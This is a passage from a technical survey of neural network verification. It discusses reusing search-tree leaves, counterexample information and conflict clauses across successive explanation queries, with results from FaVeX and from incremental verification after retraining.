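A verifier can also reuse the splits from an earlier query without assuming that any branch is still closed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) does this for explanation queries similar to those in the traffic sign task. Its tool, FaVeX, saves the leaves of the search tree and starts the next query from them instead of from the root. The leaves together cover every case, so this is safe even if the input region grows. But the verifier has to check each leaf again, whereas an inherited clause closes a node without new bounds.

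Reusing leaves made a search based on group tests more than 1.7 times as fast on two networks with 100 ReLUs. It brought no benefit on convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many ReLUs, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. Long trail clauses could fail on large networks for the same reason. The largest network for which Elsaleh and colleagues report a speedup in the 2026 experiments had 512 ReLUs.

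Reusing information about counterexamples helped FaVeX more. It starts its search from the input that came closest to changing the network's decision in the previous query, and varies only the newly freed pixels. On the small traffic sign network, reusing leaves cut the average time from 477 to 275 seconds, and adding this search cut it to 55. Many explanation queries have counterexamples, and conflict clauses do not directly help to find them.

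A verifier can also reuse the search tree when the network itself changes, for example after further training. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) start from a modified version of the old network's search tree and favour the splits that worked well there. Conflict clauses do not carry over in this case, because new weights can make a previously impossible combination of phases possible.

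For a fixed network, some clauses could remain valid even when the query is not a refinement. The rule that a must be active whenever b is active depends on the range of x2 but not on the condition on y, so it holds for every property over the same inputs. Davis and Wu propose carrying such rules from one query to the next. A verifier would have to record whether each rule relied on the output condition, which PICID's proofs already include.
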